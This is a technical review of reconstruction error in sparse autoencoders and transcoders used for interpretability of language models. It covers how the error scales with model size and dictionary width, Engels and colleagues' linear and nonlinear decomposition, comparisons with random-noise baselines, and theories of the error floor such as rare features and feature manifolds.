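### Gemma Scope 2 and the missing comparison

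A better test would use a family of models of different sizes, with dictionaries of the same width and L0 trained in the same way. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides such a set, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters.

For all five models, the release includes per-layer transcoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 features and target L0 values of 10 and 100. It also includes a finer grid at four depths (25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model), with widths of 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 and L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The learning rate and batch size are the same throughout. Training used a penalty that pulls L0 towards its target from either side, so L0 should be close to equal across models for a given target. CLTs exist only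 for the two smallest models.

The paper doesn't report how the error changes with model size, even though this grid is almost ideal for measuring it. The text refers to a plot of error against L0 for the middle of each Gemma model, but the plot covers only the 1B model. For that model, wider SAEs and higher L0 values gave better reconstruction. In a separate test of transcoders, McDougall and colleagues added a learned linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output, so that features would only need to account for the nonlinear part. This lowered the error at a given L0 for both per-layer transcoders and CLTs, but it doesn't show how the error depends on the subject model.

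The weights are public, so this gap could be filled without training anything. One could take the transcoder with 256,000 features and a target L0 of 50 from the middle of each of the five models, run them all on the same text and compare their errors. A steady rise in error with model size over this hundredfold range would be strong evidence that Gao and colleagues' result applies to MLP outputs and to other model families. If the error stayed flat, their result might be specific to the residual stream or to OpenAI's models.

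### Variation that has nothing to do with size

Reconstruction error can differ considerably between models of similar size. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports averages over all layers for SAEs on two such models. The error was 22.4 percent at an L0 of 69 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13.2 percent at an L0 of 65 on Qwen2.5-7B. This nine-point gap is almost as large as the ten-point gap between the 18-layer model and Haiku, so a comparison of two models from different families, or with different training, provides little evidence on its own about the effect of size.

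A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily make up for these differences. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) uses SAEs on two models with about a billion parameters each. A Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma-3-1B's residual stream after layer 13, leaves 12 percent of the variance unexplained. An SAE from the research organisation EleutherAI, trained on an MLP output in Llama-3.2-1B, leaves 35 percent unexplained despite having eight times as many features. The two SAEs also differ in their place in the model, training method and sparsity, and together these differences outweigh the difference in width. Error also depends on where a dictionary is applied. The same Gemma SAE leaves 21 percent of the variance unexplained when it is applied to the residual stream entering layer 13 instead of the layer's output.

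Reconstruction error can vary widely between layers of the same model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured the error of SAEs across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B on questions from a logical reasoning test. The error ranged from 1 to 18 percent, with the lowest values in layers 20 to 24 and the highest in the early and middle layers. Comparing a late layer of a small model with an early layer of a large one could therefore make the large model look many times worse, even if size had no effect. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same relative depth in all their models.

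Poorly matched comparisons can also produce the opposite trend. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct larger models better, based on one pretrained SAE each for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. But the share of features active at a time rose from 0.00026 percent for the smallest model to 0.0039 percent for the middle one and 0.03 percent for the largest, more than a 100-fold increase overall. The paper attributes the difference in error to sparsity. The SAEs also differ in relative depth and training method, so the result isn't good evidence that larger models are easier to reconstruct.

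### What dividing by the variance can hide

Dividing the squared error by the variance corrects for differences in activation scale, but other differences remain, and some of them could easily change with model size.

The first thing to check when comparing models is the formula for reconstruction error. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses two versions. During training, it divides each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activation vector and averages the results. During evaluation, it divides by the variance, as FVU does. The two can differ greatly if the mean activation vector is large relative to the variance. For example, if the squared length of the mean vector is nine times the variance, an error of 20 percent of the variance is only about 2 percent of the average squared length. With the first formula, a model with a larger mean would therefore seem easier to reconstruct,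 even if the dictionary captured no more of the variation between tokens.

Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem if most of the remaining variance lies along a few directions. For example, dictionaries for two different models might each capture a few dominant directions perfectly and half of the variance in all the others. If the dominant directions hold 60 percent of the variance in the first model and 20 percent in the second, the errors are 20 percent and 40 percent. The second dictionary appears twice as bad, even though both are equally good at representing the finer detail, which probably includes most of the specific concepts.

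A low error isn't evidence that a dictionary has found what the model learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compares TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with SAEs on an untrained version of the same model. The SAEs explained about the same fraction of the variance in both models. An untrained network hasn't learned any concepts from text, so its SAEs must rely on statistical regularities that come from the input tokens and the architecture. Such regularities could also explain some of the difference in error between two trained models.

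The same reconstruction error can also increase a model's prediction loss by different amounts. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found roughly similar errors for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. But inserting the reconstruction into the model consistently increased the loss more for the residual stream than for the other two. The effect of a given error could also differ between models of different sizes. A larger model might be more robust to an error of 20 percent, or it might be less robust because it depends on components of its activations that contribute little to the variance.

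These problems aren't serious for a width sweep on a single model, because the denominator stays the same while the dictionary changes. The denominator does change between models, which makes Gao and colleagues' comparison more convincing than Anthropic's. Their models share an architecture and training setup, so the activations are more likely to be similarly distributed. It would still be useful to repeat their comparison using a measure of how reconstruction error affects the models' predictions.

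### The Qwen3 fidelity figures

One set of results seems to contradict the idea that larger models are harder to replace. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3 models work within software that stores facts between conversations. The software uses the model to extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update or delete stored entries, and answer questions from them. Mao and colleagues trace circuits for each task with per-layer transcoders that have 163,840 features per layer at every model size.

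To check the transcoders, each replacement model was compared with its subject model on 50 prompts per task. One measure was how often the two models had the same most likely next token. The other was the KL divergence between their next-token probability distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

| Subject model | Layers | Features per dimension of the residual stream | Transcoder variant | Same top token | KL divergence |
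|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 160 | low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 64 | standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 40 | standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 32 | low L0 | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

Agreement is the same for the smallest and largest models, even though the largest has one fifth as many features per dimension. Across all the models, agreement ranges from 97.3 to 98.7 percent, or from 146 to 148 matches out of 150 prompts. A difference of two prompts is far too small to show a trend in either direction.

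The models also used different kinds of transcoder. The 0.6B and 14B models used a low-L0 variant, which has fewer active features, while the 4B and 8B models used the standard one. Both low-L0 models scored 98.7 percent, and both standard ones scored 97.3 percent. If the transcoders had been working unaided, one would expect fewer active features to reduce the match.

Mao and colleagues don't say whether the error terms were switched on, though their description of the local replacement model includes them. With error terms and frozen attention, the replacement model must agree with the original by construction, apart from rounding. The experiments used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant digits, so rounding alone could cause a few mismatches. Without error terms, the transcoders would have replaced between 28 and 40 MLPs with almost no effect on the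 predictions. That would be remarkable, since Ameisen and colleagues got only 50 percent agreement with a 10-million-feature CLT on a much smaller research model. It therefore seems more likely that the error terms were on, in which case the figures are almost no help in measuring reconstruction error.

The prompts were also easier than Anthropic's. Each ends partway through a fixed output format, just before the key word. For decisions about stored entries, the model only has to choose one of four words. Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the subject model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude what they call "boring" tokens. A replacement model could do very well on the easier prompts and poorly on Anthropic's.

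Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuits for extracting facts or answering questions in the 0.6B model, and they argue that its 98.7 percent agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. This follows only if they measured agreement without error terms. With error terms included, the outputs would have matched even if the transcoders had missed the relevant features.

### Models larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku

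Haiku was in the smallest tier of Anthropic's Claude models, so even its CLT doesn't show how much error a replacement model would have for a flagship model of the same period. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are probably larger, but their results come from single-layer SAEs and can't be compared directly with the two CLT figures.

Open models allow more freedom to experiment, but only at smaller sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes its work on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters as the largest study of feature circuits in open models at the time, and it cites the lack of open transcoders for large models as an obstacle. Gemma Scope 2 extends the range to 27 billion parameters. Researchers can measure a trend with size under controlled conditions within this range, but applying it to a frontier model would require extrapolating well beyond the data.

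## Dissections of the residual error

Width sweeps and model comparisons reduce the residual error to a single number for each dictionary. But the error is a vector that changes from token to token, and its structure can indicate what the dictionary missed and whether more features would help. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to decompose this error. It starts from the error floor in Gao and colleagues' joint law.

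### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs for three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each and dropped the first 200 positions, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activation vectors. For each SAE, they then fitted a linear map from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ to the SAE's error on that activation:

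$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

Least squares fits $B$ and $\mathbf{c}$ to 150,000 of the vectors, and the other 97,000 are the test set. The linear error is the part of the error that the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest.

A feature missing from the SAE can produce linear error. Suppose the subject model represents "is written in French" with a direction orthogonal to all its other directions, and the SAE has no feature for it. The error then contains the whole French component of each activation, and a linear map can compute that component from $\mathbf{x}$. If the direction overlaps with others, the map's output also includes interference from them, so part of the missing feature ends up in the nonlinear error.

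A linearly predictable error isn't a sign of a good dictionary. An SAE that always returned zero would have an error equal to $\mathbf{x}$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The map also doesn't make the error interpretable, since $B$ is a dense matrix with no features to inspect.

On average, the map predicted about half of the error vector's variance, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for those with a higher L0. Shrinkage does not seem to fully explain this predictability. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, and a linear map could scale them back up. But the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, whereas Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

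The size of the error was much easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Predictions were worst in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss on the token, did much worse than the full activation. The token's identity was the best predictor only in the first few layers, where models mostly process tokens one at a time.

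### Only part of the error shrinks with width

Engels and colleagues looked most closely at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which have the most SAEs to compare. In both, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance when width grew at a fixed L0, but it fell when L0 rose. Extra width therefore helped only by reducing the linear error, which also explains why a linear map predicts a smaller fraction of a wide SAE's error.

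They then extrapolated to larger widths, using SAEs with an L0 of about 60 on the 9B model. They fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error and a power law with a floor to the total error. The floor came out above the horizontal line, so some linear error would remain even at unlimited width. This divides the total into three parts, of which only the first shrinks:

- error from absent features, which is the difference between the current error and the floor;
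- permanent linear error, which is the difference between the floor and the nonlinear error;
- nonlinear error.

The following made-up numbers show how the parts fit together.

| Share of activation variance | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE | Unlimited width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Permanent linear error | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nonlinear error | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Total reconstruction error | 30% | 24% | 20% |
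| Fraction of the error that a linear map predicts | 50% | 38% | 25% |

In this example, extra width could remove only a third of the narrow SAE's error, though a researcher who saw that half of the error was linearly predictable might expect it to remove half.

The finding that nonlinear error stays flat as dictionary width grows is the least certain of these results. At four other layers, two in each Gemma model, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. The split between error from absent features and permanent linear error also depends on a fitted floor, which is just as hard to estimate here as it was for GPT-4.

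Even very wide SAEs can lack features for things the model knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites Templeton and colleagues' finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them.

O'Neill and colleagues tried narrowing the training text instead of widening the dictionary. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, then compared them with general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. At the same L0, the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance. When they repeated the decomposition, the linear error was smaller and the remaining error was more purely nonlinear. One would expect this if much of the linear error came from absent features, because an SAE that only has to cover medicine can use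 its features for rarer medical concepts. Narrowing the training text helps less with a replacement model that has to work on any prompt.

### Large and small dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared SAE errors token by token. For pairs of SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's by a single constant. The predictions were good for all pairs, though less so for pairs further apart in width. On individual tokens, as on average, the linear error shrank as width grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent.

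A narrow dictionary can therefore show roughly where a wide one will have large errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-4, an SAE one sixty-fourth as wide would take about a thousandth as much compute to train. Before training the wide one, a researcher could run the narrow one on the prompts of interest and find the tokens with the largest errors.

This forecast would be least reliable for rare concepts, because a wide dictionary's error on a few texts could fall sharply while the correlation over ordinary text hardly changed.

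### Whether the two parts differ in kind

Fitting a linear map splits any error into a predictable part and a remainder, so the split alone doesn't show that the parts have different causes. Engels and colleagues propose a model in which they do. An activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and the SAE learns only the $m$ most common features. Its error is then

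$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error},$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its strength. The introduced error consists of the SAE's own mistakes on features it has learned, such as a wrong strength or a slightly wrong direction. The 2025 journal version of the paper mentions this new category in its abstract. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. Shi and colleagues stress that the dense component is a proposed explanation, and that nobody has identified it in a trained model.

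To check the method, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations out of an SAE's outputs, so they knew every feature. They hid some features from the SAE, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

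The method failed a harder version of this test, which used sums of about 100 active directions drawn from 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions. Without noise, the nonlinear error should have stayed constant as Engels and colleagues hid more features, but it rose and then fell. They attribute this to the random directions, which lack the structure of real features. They may be right, but then how to interpret the nonlinear error depends on how features are arranged in real models, which nobody knows in detail.

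Three further tests compared the linear and nonlinear error in real SAEs. The first used the length probe described earlier. Suppose an activation is a sum of features at right angles to each other, and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when active. The squared length of the activation is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the active features. A probe whose direction is the sum of all the feature directions, each multiplied by its $s_i$, returns exactly this value, so the length of a vector made of such features should be predictable. The probe was almost perfect on activations, and it did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

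For the second test, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. Both parts came from one SAE with about 16,000 features, chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, also described each feature from examples and used the description to predict where the feature would fire. Its predictions scored about five percentage points higher for features from the linear error.

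These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. An SAE explains 41 percent of the nonlinear error, so that error has considerable structure and can't be pure noise. The linear error may also be easier to reconstruct because it is a fixed linear function of the activation, so it could be concentrated in fewer directions than the nonlinear error, regardless of what those directions mean.

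The third test measured how the error affects the subject model's predictions. Engels and colleagues inserted the SAE's reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore affects predictions about as much, for its size, as the linear error does, even though extra width may not remove it.

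### Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

One potential source of introduced error is the encoder, which selects the active features in a single step and may select poor ones. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that greedily builds the set of active features for each activation and adjusts their strengths as it goes, while keeping the decoder and the number of active features the same. Total reconstruction error fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

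This complicates the idea that most nonlinear error is introduced. If it is, most of it would have to come from inaccurate feature directions in the decoder or from the limit on the number of active features, rather than from encoder errors that a better search could fix. The limit is a plausible cause because nonlinear error falls as L0 rises.

In a second attempt, Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs earlier in the network, on the preceding residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. Depending on the component, the regression explained 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The layer-20 SAE's own output explained 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but this result is partly circular because the error is defined using that output.

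Explaining even 10 percent of the error would be useful in an attribution graph, where tracing otherwise stops at an error node. A regression like this would connect that part of the error to earlier interpretable features, and tracing could continue from them. The other 90 percent or so would remain unexplained.

### Whether SAE errors do more harm than random ones

Reconstruction error measures only how far the reconstruction is from the original, but in March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that the direction of the error also matters. In GPT-2 small, he replaced the residual stream at one layer with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. He called the errors pathological, and the result raised the possibility that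 SAEs systematically miss something the model uses.

The objection to this comparison is that the random points were too harmless. Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, falls largely on directions along which real activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to those directions. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that real activations sit on plateaus, where a small random push has little effect on the output. A push towards another real activation changed the output at a shorter distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani et al., 2024) found further evidence that the model is more sensitive to pushes towards real activations.

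However, a step from one activation towards another also removes part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected for this by scaling the difference between two unrelated activations to the right length and adding it to the original. The two activations either came from real text or were random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. After this correction, Heimersheim said he was less confident in the earlier result about sensitive directions.

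Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic noise on about 2 million tokens. Most of the gap closed with either of the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the random vectors with realistic covariance had almost the same effect. The match was looser at other layers, and an earlier forum version of the paper leaves open whether the cause is the baseline, the SAE or something particular to those layers. Engels and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say the effect "disappears" with a better baseline.

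SAE errors thus seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. Their effect resembles that of mixing in a little of another text's activation, rather than that of background noise. For ordinary SAEs at layer 6, Lee and Heimersheim also found that errors from sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) changed the output more than errors of the same length from less sparse ones.

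The comparison with random noise would need to be repeated for the errors in a replacement model, which occur in MLP outputs. Gurnee found a smaller gap for attention outputs, where the errors had 0.9 to 1.7 times the effect of random noise. He expected this because an attention output is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

### What error terms do in one circuit

Exploratory experiments on Gemma 2 2B examined what the errors contribute to subject-verb agreement. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model must choose a verb that agrees with "girls". A known circuit for this task, made of SAE features and error terms, includes a series of influential residual-stream errors at the last token. Features related to a plural subject appear around layer 18. The researchers suspected that the errors in earlier layers held intermediate steps in computing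 these features, and that these steps were spread over so many layers that no single-layer SAE had learned them.

They tested this by replacing the error terms at the last token with their averages over the dataset, in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives, fell to 0.13, where 0 means no better than replacing every part of the circuit with its average. They then restored about 25 important features per layer around layers 18 and 19 to their original values, while leaving the errors at their averages, and faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 had little effect.

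In this circuit, the errors seem to matter mostly because later features depend on them. An attribution graph would show those features as important and interpretable, but with much of their input coming from error nodes. The missing information could be a set of intermediate steps, but ordinary features that the SAEs never learned would give the same result. Shi and colleagues also note that structure spread across layers doesn't by itself force an SAE at one layer to make errors.

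Another, more mundane explanation is that removing the errors leaves activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive, so those layers might fail to compute their features even if the errors carried no specific information. Removing the linear and nonlinear errors separately would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments didn't include this.

In related experiments, researchers trained simple classifiers on the SAE error alone to detect properties of a text, such as whether a statement is true. At first, these were more accurate than classifiers trained on the full residual stream, which suggested that the error contained an unusually clear signal. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the classifiers with a better method.

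### The missing test on transcoders

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the linear and nonlinear decomposition on transcoders, although the error nodes in Anthropic's graphs represent transcoder errors. The 50 percent figure from SAEs may not apply to transcoders, because a transcoder also has to approximate the MLP's computation.

Applying the method to a transcoder also requires choosing whether the linear map predicts the error from the MLP's true output, which would be closest to the SAE version, or from the MLP's input. If it uses the input, an absent feature would often look nonlinear, because the MLP computes its output nonlinearly from its input. The linear part of the error would then be whatever a direct linear connection around the transcoder could supply. McDougall and colleagues lowered the error of their Gemma 3 transcoders by adding such a connection,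 so at least some of a standard transcoder's error is probably linear in this sense.

The closest work on transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), divides up a mismatch between Jacobians rather than the reconstruction error. It compares the Jacobian of an MLP in a Gemma model, which describes how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input, with the Jacobian of a transcoder. At any given token, each active feature contributes a rank-one matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features can't match the MLP's Jacobian better than the best rank-50 matrix does. The paper uses this limit as a benchmark to separate two causes of the mismatch. Sparsity causes the gap between the limit and a perfect match, which no amount of width can remove at a fixed L0. The rest of the mismatch is due to the features the transcoder learned, and a wider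 or better-trained dictionary could reduce it.

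## Theories of the error floor and tests on synthetic data

Decomposing the residual error shows roughly how much of it extra width could remove, but doesn't explain why the rest remains. Researchers have proposed at least four causes: a long tail of rare features, multidimensional features that use up extra width, the curvature of the activation space, and noise. The cause matters for circuit tracing because a wide enough dictionary would eventually shrink the error nodes to almost nothing if the error comes from rare features, but extra width would hardly help if it comes from noise.

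All of these theories distinguish between true features, which are the properties a subject model really represents, and latents, which are the units a dictionary learns. (Most papers call both of them features when the difference doesn't matter.)

### Rare features

Chris Olah made the case for rare features in *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, a short note edited by Adam Jermyn for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024. One of the company's SAEs had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each of them correspondingly rarer. Models may also have features for individual memorised texts. He calls rare features "dark matter" because they could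 be the vast majority of all features and still be practically impossible to find. (Engels and colleagues use the same phrase for the whole residual error, whatever its cause.)

Olah rightly presents this as a plausibility argument. A model could represent a coffee shop without a separate feature for it, by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and parts of the name.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive a scaling law from the same idea. Suppose that every true feature is either absent or present with strength 1, that all features have orthogonal directions, and that the *i*-th most common feature appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the squared error whenever it appears. One latent removes that error completely, at the cost of a small sparsity penalty.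 The best use of $N$ latents is therefore to cover the $N$ most common features, and the remaining error is the summed frequency of all the others. If frequency follows a power law, $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, this sum is

$$\sum_{i>N} c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^{\infty} c\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di = \frac{c}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The error falls as a power of the width and has no floor. Each doubling of the width removes the same fraction of the error, $1-2^{-\alpha}$.

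In the joint law for GPT-4 at *k* = 128, the error reduction per doubling of dictionary width shrinks from 8 to 3 percent as the dictionary widens, as if $\alpha$ had fallen from 0.12 to 0.04. A single power law can't produce this decline, because it gives the same fractional reduction at every doubling, but a frequency distribution with a second, much heavier tail could. If a model stores billions of facts that are all too rare for any practical dictionary, the error from those facts would stay nearly constant over every width anyone could train. This error would look like a floor even though a large enough dictionary could remove it.

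Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from how often latents fire in some of the public Gemma Scope SAEs. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matches one true feature. That appears to be a slip, because in their own definition frequency falls as rank to the power $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would give an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43. Negative values can't hold for an unlimited number of features, because the features' frequencies would add up to infinity. The curve must therefore get steeper or stop somewhere beyond the measured range, and in either case the measured slopes provide little information about the tail that matters here.

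Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, assumes that language models also learn features in order of frequency. The exponents of the models' own scaling laws would then equal $\alpha$. Two well-known studies put those exponents at 0.07 and 0.34, which would correspond to reductions of 5 and 21 percent per doubling. The lower value is within the range implied by the joint law.

Learning rare features also takes a lot of training data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a theory of prediction loss in language models, uses separate exponents for a feature's frequency and its contribution to the loss. If frequency falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-z}$ and the contribution to the loss falls as $r^{-b}$, the loss from features that have not yet appeared in the data falls as $D^{-(b-1)/z}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. In Michaud and colleagues' derivation, every feature has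 the same strength, so $b$ and $z$ both equal $1+\alpha$ and the exponent becomes $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

The $N$-th feature appears about once in every $N^{1+\alpha}$ tokens (up to a constant), so the number of tokens would have to grow faster than the width. Gao and colleagues found that training to convergence needed only about $n^{0.65}$ tokens for GPT-4. The two are compatible if the average error levels off before the dictionary has learned the rarest features. A researcher who stops training at that point might miss the features that the extra width was meant to add.

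The derivation also assumes that any number of latents can fire at once, whereas circuit tracing keeps L0 low. If a token has 100 active true features but only *k* = 32 latents can fire, a dictionary that matches the true features perfectly still leaves out 68 of them. Training would not produce that dictionary anyway. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves, for orthogonal features, that when some inputs have more than *k* active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error. Tilting one latent slightly towards a second feature lowers the error, because the latent then captures part of the second feature on tokens where that feature's own latent is not among the *k* that fire. A wider dictionary could also learn separate latents for common combinations of features, which would lower the error without revealing any new concepts.

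### Feature manifolds

Some properties vary continuously or in a cycle, and a single direction doesn't represent them well. The curve or surface that such a property traces out in a model's activations is called a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with the days of the week forming a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to that of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

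The simplest example is a circle in a plane. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reproduce every point on it exactly, but most points need two active latents. With more latents, each one can specialise in a short arc, so a single active latent gives a good approximation. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. If only one latent may fire at a time, the average error depends on the number of latents as follows:

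| Latents on the circle | Arc covered by each | Average share of variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 5% |
| 24 | 15° | 0.6% |

When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. The extra latents do little for interpretability, since four directions already describe the circle. Using latents to tile a common manifold also leaves fewer for rarer features.

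How many latents should go to each feature? Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents, including both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The SAE then has to solve

$$\min_{n_1,n_2,\ldots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

This form requires each latent to respond to only one feature and different features to occupy orthogonal subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both conditions. They take the rest of the model from Ari Brill's 2024 work on how neural networks divide their capacity, and assume that $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$ for every feature. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same to every feature, so $p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is constant and

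$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

The outcome depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger. If $\alpha < \beta$, tiling a manifold with more latents soon does little to reduce the loss, so the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as in the rare-feature case. If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. The number of features covered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide would cover only 25 times as many features.

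A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold and all the others simple on-off features. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A hand calculation gives a similar result. The last latent on the manifold must reduce the loss by as much as the last on-off feature covered, which has rank $m$, so $\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)} = m^{-1.5}$, where $n$ is the number of latents on the manifold. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ equal to 97 million, $m$ is about 2.9 million.

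Even in this regime the loss keeps falling, by about 3 percent per doubling if $\beta = 0.05$. Manifolds could therefore explain very slow progress, but not a true floor. They would also make the error curve misleading, because most of the improvement would come from finer tiling of manifolds the dictionary had already found.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs are in this regime, mainly because of tests on single artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling slowly as latents were added. For the higher-dimensional spheres, it did not plateau up to at least 10,000 latents, and spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, with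 both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

The second case is probably more realistic, because a model can represent a property more or less strongly. In another note from July 2024, Anthropic argues that greater intensity should scale the vector up, so each point on the manifold becomes a ray from the origin. But Anthropic also suggests in the note that a model might bend a simple manifold through many additional dimensions to keep nearby points distinguishable. Michaud and colleagues didn't test such "ripples" and aren't sure how SAEs would handle them.

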